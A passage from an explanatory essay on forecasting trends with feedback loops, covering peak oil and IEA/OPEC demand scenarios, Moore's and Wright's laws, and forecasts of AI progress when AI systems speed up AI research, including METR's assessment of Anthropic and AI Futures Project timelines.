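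Defenders also argue that conventional oil, the kind Hubbert was forecasting, has behaved much as the theory predicts. MarineLink's *OPEC Maintains Robust Oil Growth Forecast Over Next Four Years* (2026) reports OPEC's estimate that US shale crude peaked in 2025 at just over 9 million barrels a day. Subtracting this from the US total leaves about 4.5 million, less than half the 1970 figure. Worldwide, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly oil-importing countries, concluded in 2010 that conventional crude had peaked in 2006 at about 70 million barrels a day.

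Shale oil is also expensive to produce. In a 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, companies needed about $65 a barrel on average to profit from a new well. In 1956, oil sold for about $3 a barrel, or a little over $30 in today's money. Shale wells lose most of their output within a few years, so companies have to keep drilling to maintain production. If OPEC is right about 2025, shale may be following its own Hubbert curve.

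These points support the limited claim that production of each type of oil tends to rise and then fall as the cheapest deposits run out, but they do not support the forecast of total output. Leaving shale out of the total makes the curve fit, but someone planning a refinery in 1990 needed to know how much oil there would be, whatever rock it came from. A plateau in conventional oil may also be partly a response to shale, since companies that can drill shale have less reason to look for expensive oil elsewhere.

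### From a peak in supply to a peak in demand

Most forecasters now expect that if oil output peaks in the next few decades, it will be because demand falls. In that case, the amount of recoverable oil matters much less than electric cars, fuel standards and the policies behind them.

The IEA's annual World Energy Outlook gives several scenarios, and *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, from the 2025 edition, states that none of them is a forecast. News reports often treat them as forecasts anyway. For example, MarineLink contrasts OPEC's outlook with the IEA's by reporting that the IEA "said" demand will reach 113 million barrels a day by mid-century, a figure from one scenario.

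| Scenario | Oil demand, million barrels a day | Policy response it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| IEA Current Policies (2025) | 105 in 2035, 113 in 2050 | Governments keep existing laws and add nothing |
| IEA Stated Policies (2025) | Levels off at 102 around 2030, then slowly declines | Governments also carry out policies they have formally proposed, but do not necessarily meet their targets |
| IEA Stated Policies (2026) | Just over 101 in 2035 | Much the same, updated for a year of new policy |
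| IEA Additional Response (2026) | 97 in 2035, 85 in 2050 | Governments react to the Iran war by speeding up electrification, efficiency and fuel switching |
| OPEC (2026) | 113 in 2030, 124 in 2050 | Governments weaken or reverse policies that reduce oil use |

The 2035 figure for Current Policies is from Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025), and the 2026 IEA figures are from The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. OPEC starts from a higher total than the IEA, partly because it counts biofuels, so changes over time are easier to compare than levels. OPEC expects demand to grow by 19 million barrels a day between 2025 and 2050, while in Current Policies it grows by 13 million from 2024.

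The IEA also has a net-zero scenario, which starts from a climate target and works backwards to the policies needed. It is useful for planning, but it doesn't predict how governments will respond.

The IEA's Current Policies scenario includes fewer policies than Stated Policies, and it also assumes that new technologies face higher barriers. Under Current Policies, electric cars stall at about 40% of sales after 2035, whereas under Stated Policies they pass 50% by then. Annual additions of solar power also stay near today's level under Current Policies, although panels have become much cheaper as production has grown. The gap between the two scenarios therefore reflects both the extra policies and the different assumptions about barriers to technology.

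The IEA dropped its Current Policies scenario after 2019 and brought it back in 2025 under pressure from Washington, according to AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states. *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* (2026), a critique by the think tank NCEA, welcomed the change because the earlier scenarios had rested on "aspirations or promises". The IEA's Stated Policies scenario still had demand levelling off around 2030. Many commentators thought the IEA had abandoned its forecast of a peak, but AGSI points out that they were comparing two different scenarios.

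As NCEA points out, governments often fail to do what they announce. But assuming that they will do nothing new for 25 years is also a strong assumption, and an especially doubtful one if oil becomes scarcer. In the Current Policies scenario, today's oil surplus soon disappears, the price rises, and companies have to add 25 million barrels a day of new supply by 2035. The model lets drillers respond to the higher price but keeps government policy fixed.

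This omission became hard to overlook in 2026, when war restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Xinhua's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand forecast amid Hormuz disruption* (2026) reports that in August the IEA expected demand to fall by 1.6 million barrels a day that year, partly because of high fuel prices. By contrast, OPEC still expected demand to grow by 0.2 million barrels a day in October, according to Enerdata's *OPEC sees global oil demand growth at 0.2 mb/d in 2026* (2026).

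Whether the shock will have a lasting effect depends largely on policy. Evans (2026) notes in the Carbon Brief article *IEA* that the IEA's main scenarios changed little from 2025 despite the crisis. The agency modelled the possible reaction in a separate Additional Response case, in which electric vehicles alone displace more than 11 million barrels a day. In Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID*, Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution says she expects the disruption to change both policy and consumer behaviour because it was frightening as well as large. Her view is a judgement about how governments and drivers will react, and the IEA attaches no probability to such a reaction.

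These outlooks may themselves affect demand. If producers believe that demand will peak soon, they may drill less, which would raise the price and reduce demand. If they believe OPEC, which says the industry needs to invest $17.7 trillion by 2050, they may build too much capacity, and the resulting cheap oil would slow the move to electric cars. Either forecast would then be partly self-fulfilling. OPEC's members depend on oil income, so they have reason to prefer that customers expect growth. But a forecast that persuaded every rival producer to invest would help cause a glut, which would hurt OPEC's members.

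## Forecasting technologies that improve as they are used: Moore's law and learning curves

Many manufactured goods get cheaper as companies make more of them, whereas oil tends to get more expensive to extract as the cheapest deposits are used up. Lower prices for manufactured goods attract more buyers, and the extra sales lead to more production and pay for more research. This reinforcing loop can keep a technology improving at a steady rate for decades, which tempts forecasters to extrapolate the trend without examining what sustains it.

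### What Moore forecast

Moore's law began as a forecast about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) considered how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but also makes it more likely that a defect will ruin the chip. So at any time, some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50, and it had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

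Moore's forecast for 1975 was slightly too high. According to The Durango Herald, Intel, which Moore had since co-founded, was designing chips with 32,000 components that year, one doubling short of the forecast.

In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. The largest chips had become about 20 times bigger, and finer lines allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these explained a 640-fold increase. Another factor of about 100 came from designs that wasted less of the surface. Since little waste remained, Moore thought design could add at most a factor of four, and forecast that the number of components would double about every two years by the end of the decade.

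Moore predicted the new pace correctly, but it began sooner than he expected. Mollick (2006) explains that Moore was counting on a new kind of memory chip to use up the last of the wasted space. The chip failed because natural radiation disturbed it, so progress slowed almost at once instead of over five years. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months.

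Mollick also argues that the law looks more accurate than it was because people kept redefining it. It first described the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, then the density of memory chips, and later the number of transistors in processors and their speed. Before looking at the data, anyone judging such a forecast has to settle which variable it was about.

### How the forecast became a schedule

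Making a chip takes many steps that depend on each other, and different companies supply the tools and materials for each. A machine that prints finer lines is of little use until the chemicals and inspection equipment for those lines are ready. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody argues that these companies needed a common target because they could not see each other's plans, and that Moore's law gave them one.

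The US industry association drew up its first technology roadmap in 1992. By the end of the decade the roadmap had become the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, with partners in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It listed the dimensions and tolerances that chipmakers would need each year for about the next 15 years, and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. A toolmaker or a university laboratory could look up what had to be ready and when.

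The 1994 edition of the roadmap scheduled features of 180 nanometres for 2001 and 130 nanometres for 2004, but chipmakers reached them in about 1999 and 2001. Each company knew that its rivals were working to the published dates and wanted to be ahead of them. If the roadmap sped up the industry, it helped make its own dates too late, much as the forecast of a 6% rise in house prices pushed them up by 8%.

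### Whether the forecast caused the trend

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, argues that a steady technological trend persists partly because engineers believe it will. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, supercomputer designers broadly agreed that speeds would rise tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer therefore aimed for ten times the speed of its predecessor. Faster chips would probably provide a factor of four, so the designer used several processors at once to get the remaining factor of 2.5. The shared estimate also discouraged designers from aiming higher, because a faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail.

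Moore came to share this view. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

The early history fits this explanation badly. Moore told Mollick, referring to 1975, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it", yet by then the number of components on a chip had been growing exponentially for well over a decade. Companies also had reasons to shrink transistors regardless of any forecast, because until the mid-2000s smaller ones were cheaper and faster and used less power. Mollick attributes much of the steady pace after 1975 to foreign competition and to demand for memory chips, which producers could rarely meet.

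Other technologies have improved exponentially without a famous law or an industry roadmap. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that costs fell roughly exponentially across 62 technologies, including beer. Chips improved much faster than most, but their progress could have been exponential even if Moore's law had not been a self-fulfilling prophecy.

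The forecast probably affected when progress happened more than whether it happened. A shared date can help keep a toolmaker from being three years late, but it can't make an impossible tool work. MacKenzie accepts this limit and notes that many widely believed predictions about technology have turned out false. In 2015, while the roadmap was still in use, Intel announced that its own generations were taking closer to two and a half years than two.

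### The research behind each doubling

The trend also depended on a rapidly growing research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They measured research effort by dividing the main semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. In the working-paper version, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while density grew at a steady 35% a year, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year.

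The factor depends on which spending is counted. Weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors lowers the factor to 8, and a broader measure raises it to 26. Every version shows a large rise in effort.

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that constant exponential growth is an odd standard for judging whether ideas are getting "harder" to find. Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add far more transistors than the first did and could be expected to take more people. The objection is fair, but it does not help someone extrapolating Moore's law, who is already assuming constant exponential growth.

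Suppose the research effort needed for each doubling keeps rising by its average of about 14%, but companies stop adding researchers. If the next doubling takes two years, the one after it takes 2.3 years and the sixth takes almost four. A plain extrapolation of the trend therefore holds only if research effort keeps growing by about 7% a year.

Research effort is endogenous because chip sales pay for it. MacKenzie reports that Cray Research, a supercomputer maker, set its research budget at 15% of revenue. Under a rule like this, weak sales would reduce research, which would slow product improvement and weaken later sales. AI systems that do part of the research could make progress depend less on spending.

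### Chip scaling in 2026

Progress in packing transistors more densely has slowed well below Moore's pace. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began volume production of its "3-nanometre" generation at the end of 2022 and its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025. It puts the gain in density at about 15%. Doubling every two years would have brought a gain of about 180% over the same period. (The names of the generations no longer describe the size of any part of the chip.)

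Total transistor counts look better because manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's main AI processor of 2020 had 54 billion transistors on one piece. Its 2026 processor, Rubin, has 336 billion, most of them on two pieces. The count per processor has doubled about every 2.3 years, but the count per piece only about every 3.7 years. Someone could use the first figure to argue that Moore's law is nearly intact, or the second to argue that it is over. Mollick described this problem of shifting definitions.

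The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016, and a successor with a broader scope replaced it. By then, only a handful of companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips. The slowdown began before the roadmap ended, but the loss of a shared schedule may have made later progress less regular.

### Wright's law and the loop through demand

A rule older than Moore's law relates improvement to production rather than to time. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a fixed share each time the total number built doubled. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied better ways to make a fixed design, not new designs. Later researchers have applied the rule much more widely, usually under the name "learning curve" or "experience curve".

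If C is the cost of a unit and Q is the cumulative number produced, Wright's law is

C = aQ^(−b)

where a is a constant and b sets how fast cost falls. If each doubling of Q lowers cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32.

On its own, the law gives cost once someone supplies a forecast of production. But production depends partly on cost. Suppose prices follow costs and demand has a price elasticity of 1.5, meaning that a 1% lower price raises sales by about 1.5%. Suppose also that rising incomes and other outside causes would make demand grow 10% a year at constant prices. Once growth is steady, annual and cumulative production grow at the same rate, g. Cost then falls at 0.32g, which adds 1.5 × 0.32g to the growth of demand:

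g = 10% + 0.48g, so g ≈ 19%

Cost therefore falls by about 6% a year. A forecaster who left out the loop and assumed that production grows 10% a year would project a fall of only about 3% a year. After ten years, cost would be 54% of its starting level with the loop and 72% without it.

The 0.48 is the loop gain, here applied to growth rates. It is the product of the elasticity and b, so the result is sensitive to both:

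| Price elasticity | Loop gain | Growth in production per year | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 12% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 19% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 51% | 16% |

The rates are continuously compounded. At an elasticity of about 3.1, the gain reaches 1, and growth would speed up until something stopped it, such as a shortage of materials or everyone already owning the product.

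The loop also increases the effect of policy. In the main example, a subsidy that adds one percentage point to outside demand growth adds almost two points to production growth, provided that production itself lowers cost.

### Why the learning rate may be wrong

The same loop makes b hard to estimate. *Bending the learning curve* (Witajewski-Baltvilks, 2015) identifies the assumption that cost has no effect on demand as one of the most problematic in standard estimates. Suppose companies learn nothing from production, but university research lowers the cost of a product by 5% a year. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5 and other factors raise demand by 10% a year, sales grow 17.5% a year. A forecaster who plots cost against cumulative production will find a learning curve in which cost falls 18% per doubling, even though a subsidy that doubled production would not lower the cost.

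Some learning curves fitted to real data are implausible. In the data assembled for *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), the fitted curve for milk implies an 83% improvement per doubling. Production grew by less than 1% a year while performance improved by 2%, so the formula attributes decades of progress to a small increase in production, when that progress probably had other causes.

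Direct measures of research, and increases in production that low prices did not cause, help to separate learning from other progress. Jamasb (2007) jointly estimated the effects of research and deployment for a range of energy technologies, and generally found that research lowered costs more. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered aircraft and ships because it needed them rather than because they had become cheap. They found that production experience and progress over time contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs.

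If half the apparent learning in the main example came from other causes, b would be about 0.16 and the loop gain 0.24. Costs would also fall each year regardless of production. The forecast for an ordinary year might hardly change, but the expected benefit of a subsidy would be much smaller.

### Testing Wright's law against time

Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law with other formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year and then comparing its forecasts with what followed. One of the other formulas was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law forecast best, but the generalised Moore's law was almost as accurate. The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than the differences between formulas.

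Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test on 51 technologies, mostly fitting six years of data and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. Wright's law was again only slightly better than Moore's law. Its forecasts also used the actual later production, which a real forecaster would not know.

The two laws give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling also falls by a fixed percentage each year. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown by about 32% a year and that b was 0.38. Multiplying these gives a fall in cost of about 12% a year, the same as the time trend.

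Uneven growth in production would help distinguish the two laws, but adding up production over the years smooths out the swings. Suppose annual production grows 10% a year on average, with typical swings of 10 percentage points. Lafond and colleagues' approximation implies that the growth of cumulative production then swings by only about two points. Most of the data therefore contain little information about which law is right.

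The two laws give different forecasts when the growth of production changes. If the growth of solar production halved to 16% a year, Wright's law would predict that costs fall 6% a year, while the time trend would still predict 12%. For a forecast of business as usual, Lafond and colleagues recommend the time trend, because it is simpler and doesn't need a forecast of production. Someone deciding whether to subsidise production has to use Wright's law or a fuller causal model, because under the time trend, the decision makes no difference to costs.

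Both methods leave wide uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that one formula describes how time-trend forecast errors grow with the forecast range across 53 technologies. The version for Wright's law implies that ten years of steady production growth would bring the price of solar panels to about 30% of its starting level, with a 95% interval from 9% to 97%. The interval does not include uncertainty about production. It may also be too narrow for a new technology, because the datasets come largely from published learning curves, and people rarely publish curves for products that never got cheaper.

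### The record of official solar scenarios

Official energy scenarios underestimated solar power for years. In 2010, the IEA's main scenario projected that the world would reach 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, a level it actually reached in early 2015. Later editions raised the starting point but repeatedly showed annual installations staying roughly flat. Lafond and colleagues noted that academic and professional studies, including the IEA's, generally assumed that solar growth would slow, for reasons such as the difficulty of storing energy.

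A forecast of flat annual installations implies that costs will fall slowly, and slowly falling costs can make the flat forecast look reasonable. Suppose capacity starts at 180 gigawatts and grows by 40 a year, about the rate of installation in 2014. The first doubling takes four and a half years and the second takes nine. If each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by only 36% in 13.5 years, which seems to confirm that demand will not take off. The two doublings actually took about six years.

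Models used in climate-policy research made a similar error about cost. Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but the cost actually fell by about 15% a year.

Underestimating deployment explains only part of this. World solar capacity grew about 18-fold in that decade. A forecaster who had known this in advance and assumed that cost falls 20% with each doubling of capacity would have projected a fall of about 9% a year. That is much closer to the actual rate than the published projections were, but still too slow, so either learning was faster than usual or other causes also lowered the cost.

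The IEA replies, as it does about oil, that its scenarios are not forecasts, and governments did later strengthen their support for solar. The US Energy Information Administration similarly defends its reference case, which generally assumes that current laws stay as written. For years, its projections had tax credits for wind and solar expiring on schedule, while Congress kept extending them.

As with Report 9, a change in government policy does not by itself make the scenarios wrong, but they must still capture how cheaper panels raise demand when policy stays the same. China ended national subsidies for new large solar plants in 2021, yet its annual installations rose from 55 gigawatts that year to about 277 in 2024. State planning and lending still helped, but new subsidies cannot explain a fivefold rise.

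The agencies could answer more of the criticism by rerunning their old models with the policies governments actually adopted, as Howerton and Lessler recommend for epidemic scenarios. If the corrected projections still fell far short, the error would lie in how the models represent cost and demand, not in the policy assumptions.

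## Forecasting AI progress when AI speeds up AI research

Cheaper solar panels bring more sales, which pay for research into the next panels. AI has a more direct feedback loop because AI systems can do some of the research themselves, such as writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to try next. As the systems improve, they do more of this work, which leads to further improvements.

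This loop is reinforcing, and forecasts of AI progress now differ largely because forecasters disagree about how strong it is.

### A model of the loop

Much of the debate uses a model that economists developed for research in general. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = cR^λ/A^β

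where c is a constant. The return to research effort, λ, is below 1 if doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The other exponent, β, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the pace that the same effort can achieve. Steady progress then requires ever more effort, as it did under Moore's law.

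Once AI does all the research, effort grows as the software improves. If R is proportional to A, the model becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. (The ratio λ/β is the loop gain, applied to growth rates.)

Let β be 1. If λ is 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If λ is 0.7, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, and the next takes 1.23 times as long. Small differences per doubling add up quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

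| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 39 months | 15 years |

With λ at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would take less than four years in total. Something outside the model has to stop the growth before then.

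Estimates of λ/β come mostly from other kinds of software, because the data on AI research cover few years and are mostly private. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated a ratio of about 0.8 for chess programs and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide uncertainty. A 2025 model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. These estimates are compatible with either a runaway or a slowdown.

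### Computing power and the work that AI cannot do

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI that does research does not by itself produce more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by 100 and computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 13 times as fast.

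This can be enough to stop a runaway. Suppose that λ is 1.2 when labour and computing power grow together. If only labour grows, the exponent in the growth model falls from λ − β to 0.55λ − β, which is −0.34. Each doubling then takes 1.27 times as long as the last. Progress could still accelerate if useful labour grew more than 1.5 times as fast as A. This is possible because a small improvement can let AI finish a task it used to fail.

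The formula also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of computing power. If each idea needs an experiment of a fixed size, extra labour stops helping once all the chips are in use.

Work that AI cannot do has a similar effect. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes at most ten times as fast. If AI does 99%, the limit is a hundred times. Automating the last few tasks can therefore matter more than automating the first half, and the speed-up may look modest until automation is nearly complete.

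This limit makes the amount of code a poor measure of research. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argues that if engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise would then mean either that AI also sped up the other work or that much of the extra code needs less thought and is probably worth less.

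### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the strength of the feedback loop. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

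METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

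The estimated acceleration depends partly on which models the analysis includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump, with the same trend before and after it. Including unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration much more likely. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models are.

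METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for a forecast, but the public has to take it largely on trust.

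### How much of the speed-up came from AI

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the size of this effect in three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If training compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
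2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings the estimate to about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, but such reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

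Tadepalli thinks that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. This is separate from the compute used to train finished models, which METR ruled out as the cause of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's formula, progress doubles if labour and research compute both double, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and its actual spending on experiments would be better evidence.

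Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop in AI research into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now considers the first link much stronger than before. Davidson also argues that researchers have already sped up progress about twofold without running short of compute, which rules out the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck on the second link. But if research compute grew as well, the speed-up does not show that more labour alone was enough. Even if Davidson is right, compute could become the limit later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs.

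### Forecasts with and without the loop

Five days after METR's report came out, the forecasting group AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast (roughly 2^0.8). They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

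They used several methods, and most of the simple ones leave out the loop:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Models further speed-up from AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | No |
| Extend the recent shift of Anthropic's research tasks towards AI | Late 2027 | No |
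| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 | Yes |

The full model gives an earlier date partly because of the loop and partly because it usually assumes that AI already has better research taste. Requiring simulations to also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 made the forecasts later.

The dates agree fairly well, but several of the methods share evidence. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4. If AI caused half of a doubling rather than 80%, its contribution would be 1.4. The full model also had a poor record. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. The February date therefore comes from a small set of simulations that had seemed very unlikely, and the authors have not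 settled why the model was wrong.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also take the loop seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended work, and most tests of AI research cover the easily checked tasks. In their own early test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. In the growth model, people would still have to do this kind of work. Kapoor et al. plan to repeat the test often, since a result for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

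Their other argument concerns a different variable, the speed at which AI changes society. They expect people and organisations to limit that speed even if AI itself improves quickly. A drug that AI designs in a day may still need years of clinical trials. A forecaster could therefore accept the AI Futures Project's dates for AI research and still expect medicine to change slowly.

Ege Erdil has given much longer estimates. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu put human-level AI about three decades away. The interview came before the acceleration that METR measured. Erdil has long argued that labour and computing power complement each other in AI research, so adding AI researchers without more chips soon yields little extra progress. In the growth model, this means a low exponent on labour.

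### Why extending a trend can miss in either direction

Suppose AI suddenly raises research effort tenfold but then gets no better at research. With β at 1 and λ at 0.7, progress immediately becomes five times as fast. As ideas get harder to find, progress slows to its old rate, leaving A about five times as high as it would otherwise have been. A forecast that extended the trend from before the change would end up more than two doublings too low, while one that extended the trend from the fast months would soon be far too high. If AI instead kept getting better at research, and λ were above β, even the forecast based on the fast months could be too low.

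Forecasts of METR's "time horizon" have been both too high and too low. The time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). That jump did not happen, but the horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 210 days historically.

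Five months later, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra extended the trend and forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the next version reached about 12 hours by early March, completing more than half of the doublings expected for the year. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the test tasks were long enough to challenge the model.

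The loop did not necessarily cause these misses. Greenblatt was considering larger training runs, not AI doing research, and a trend can change for many reasons. Other factors can also counteract the loop. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and the human workforce to grow more slowly, which would slow progress before counting any help from AI.

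The choice of measure adds further uncertainty. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the AI Futures Project was relying less on time horizons because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. The group came to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers, which is closer to AI's effect on the pace of AI research.

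### Forecasts that affect investment and policy

A forecast that powerful AI is near could be self-fulfilling if it attracts investors, who pay for more chips and researchers, or self-defeating if it persuades governments or companies to slow down.

The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the AI Futures Project's scenario of superhuman AI. *AI 2027* states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that it aims for accuracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Readers who missed this distinction were responding to a more urgent forecast than the one actually made.

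There is little evidence that *AI 2027* sped up investment. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, in January 2025, more than two months before the scenario came out. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted human-level AI within five years. Their forecasts probably matter more to investors than the scenario does, but, like the chip industry's roadmap, they are also partly plans. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

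A clearer case of a forecast attracting money is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It argued that human-level AI was plausible by 2027. Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by summer 2025. But buying existing shares does not directly pay for research, and many investors were already optimistic about AI.

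Most of the evidence on whether forecasts make people more cautious shows only that the forecasts got attention. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and the AI Futures Project has published proposals for regulation. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for the industry to pause or substantially slow its most advanced work. If the industry did so, their dates for 2027 would not apply, because they had assumed no such slowdown.

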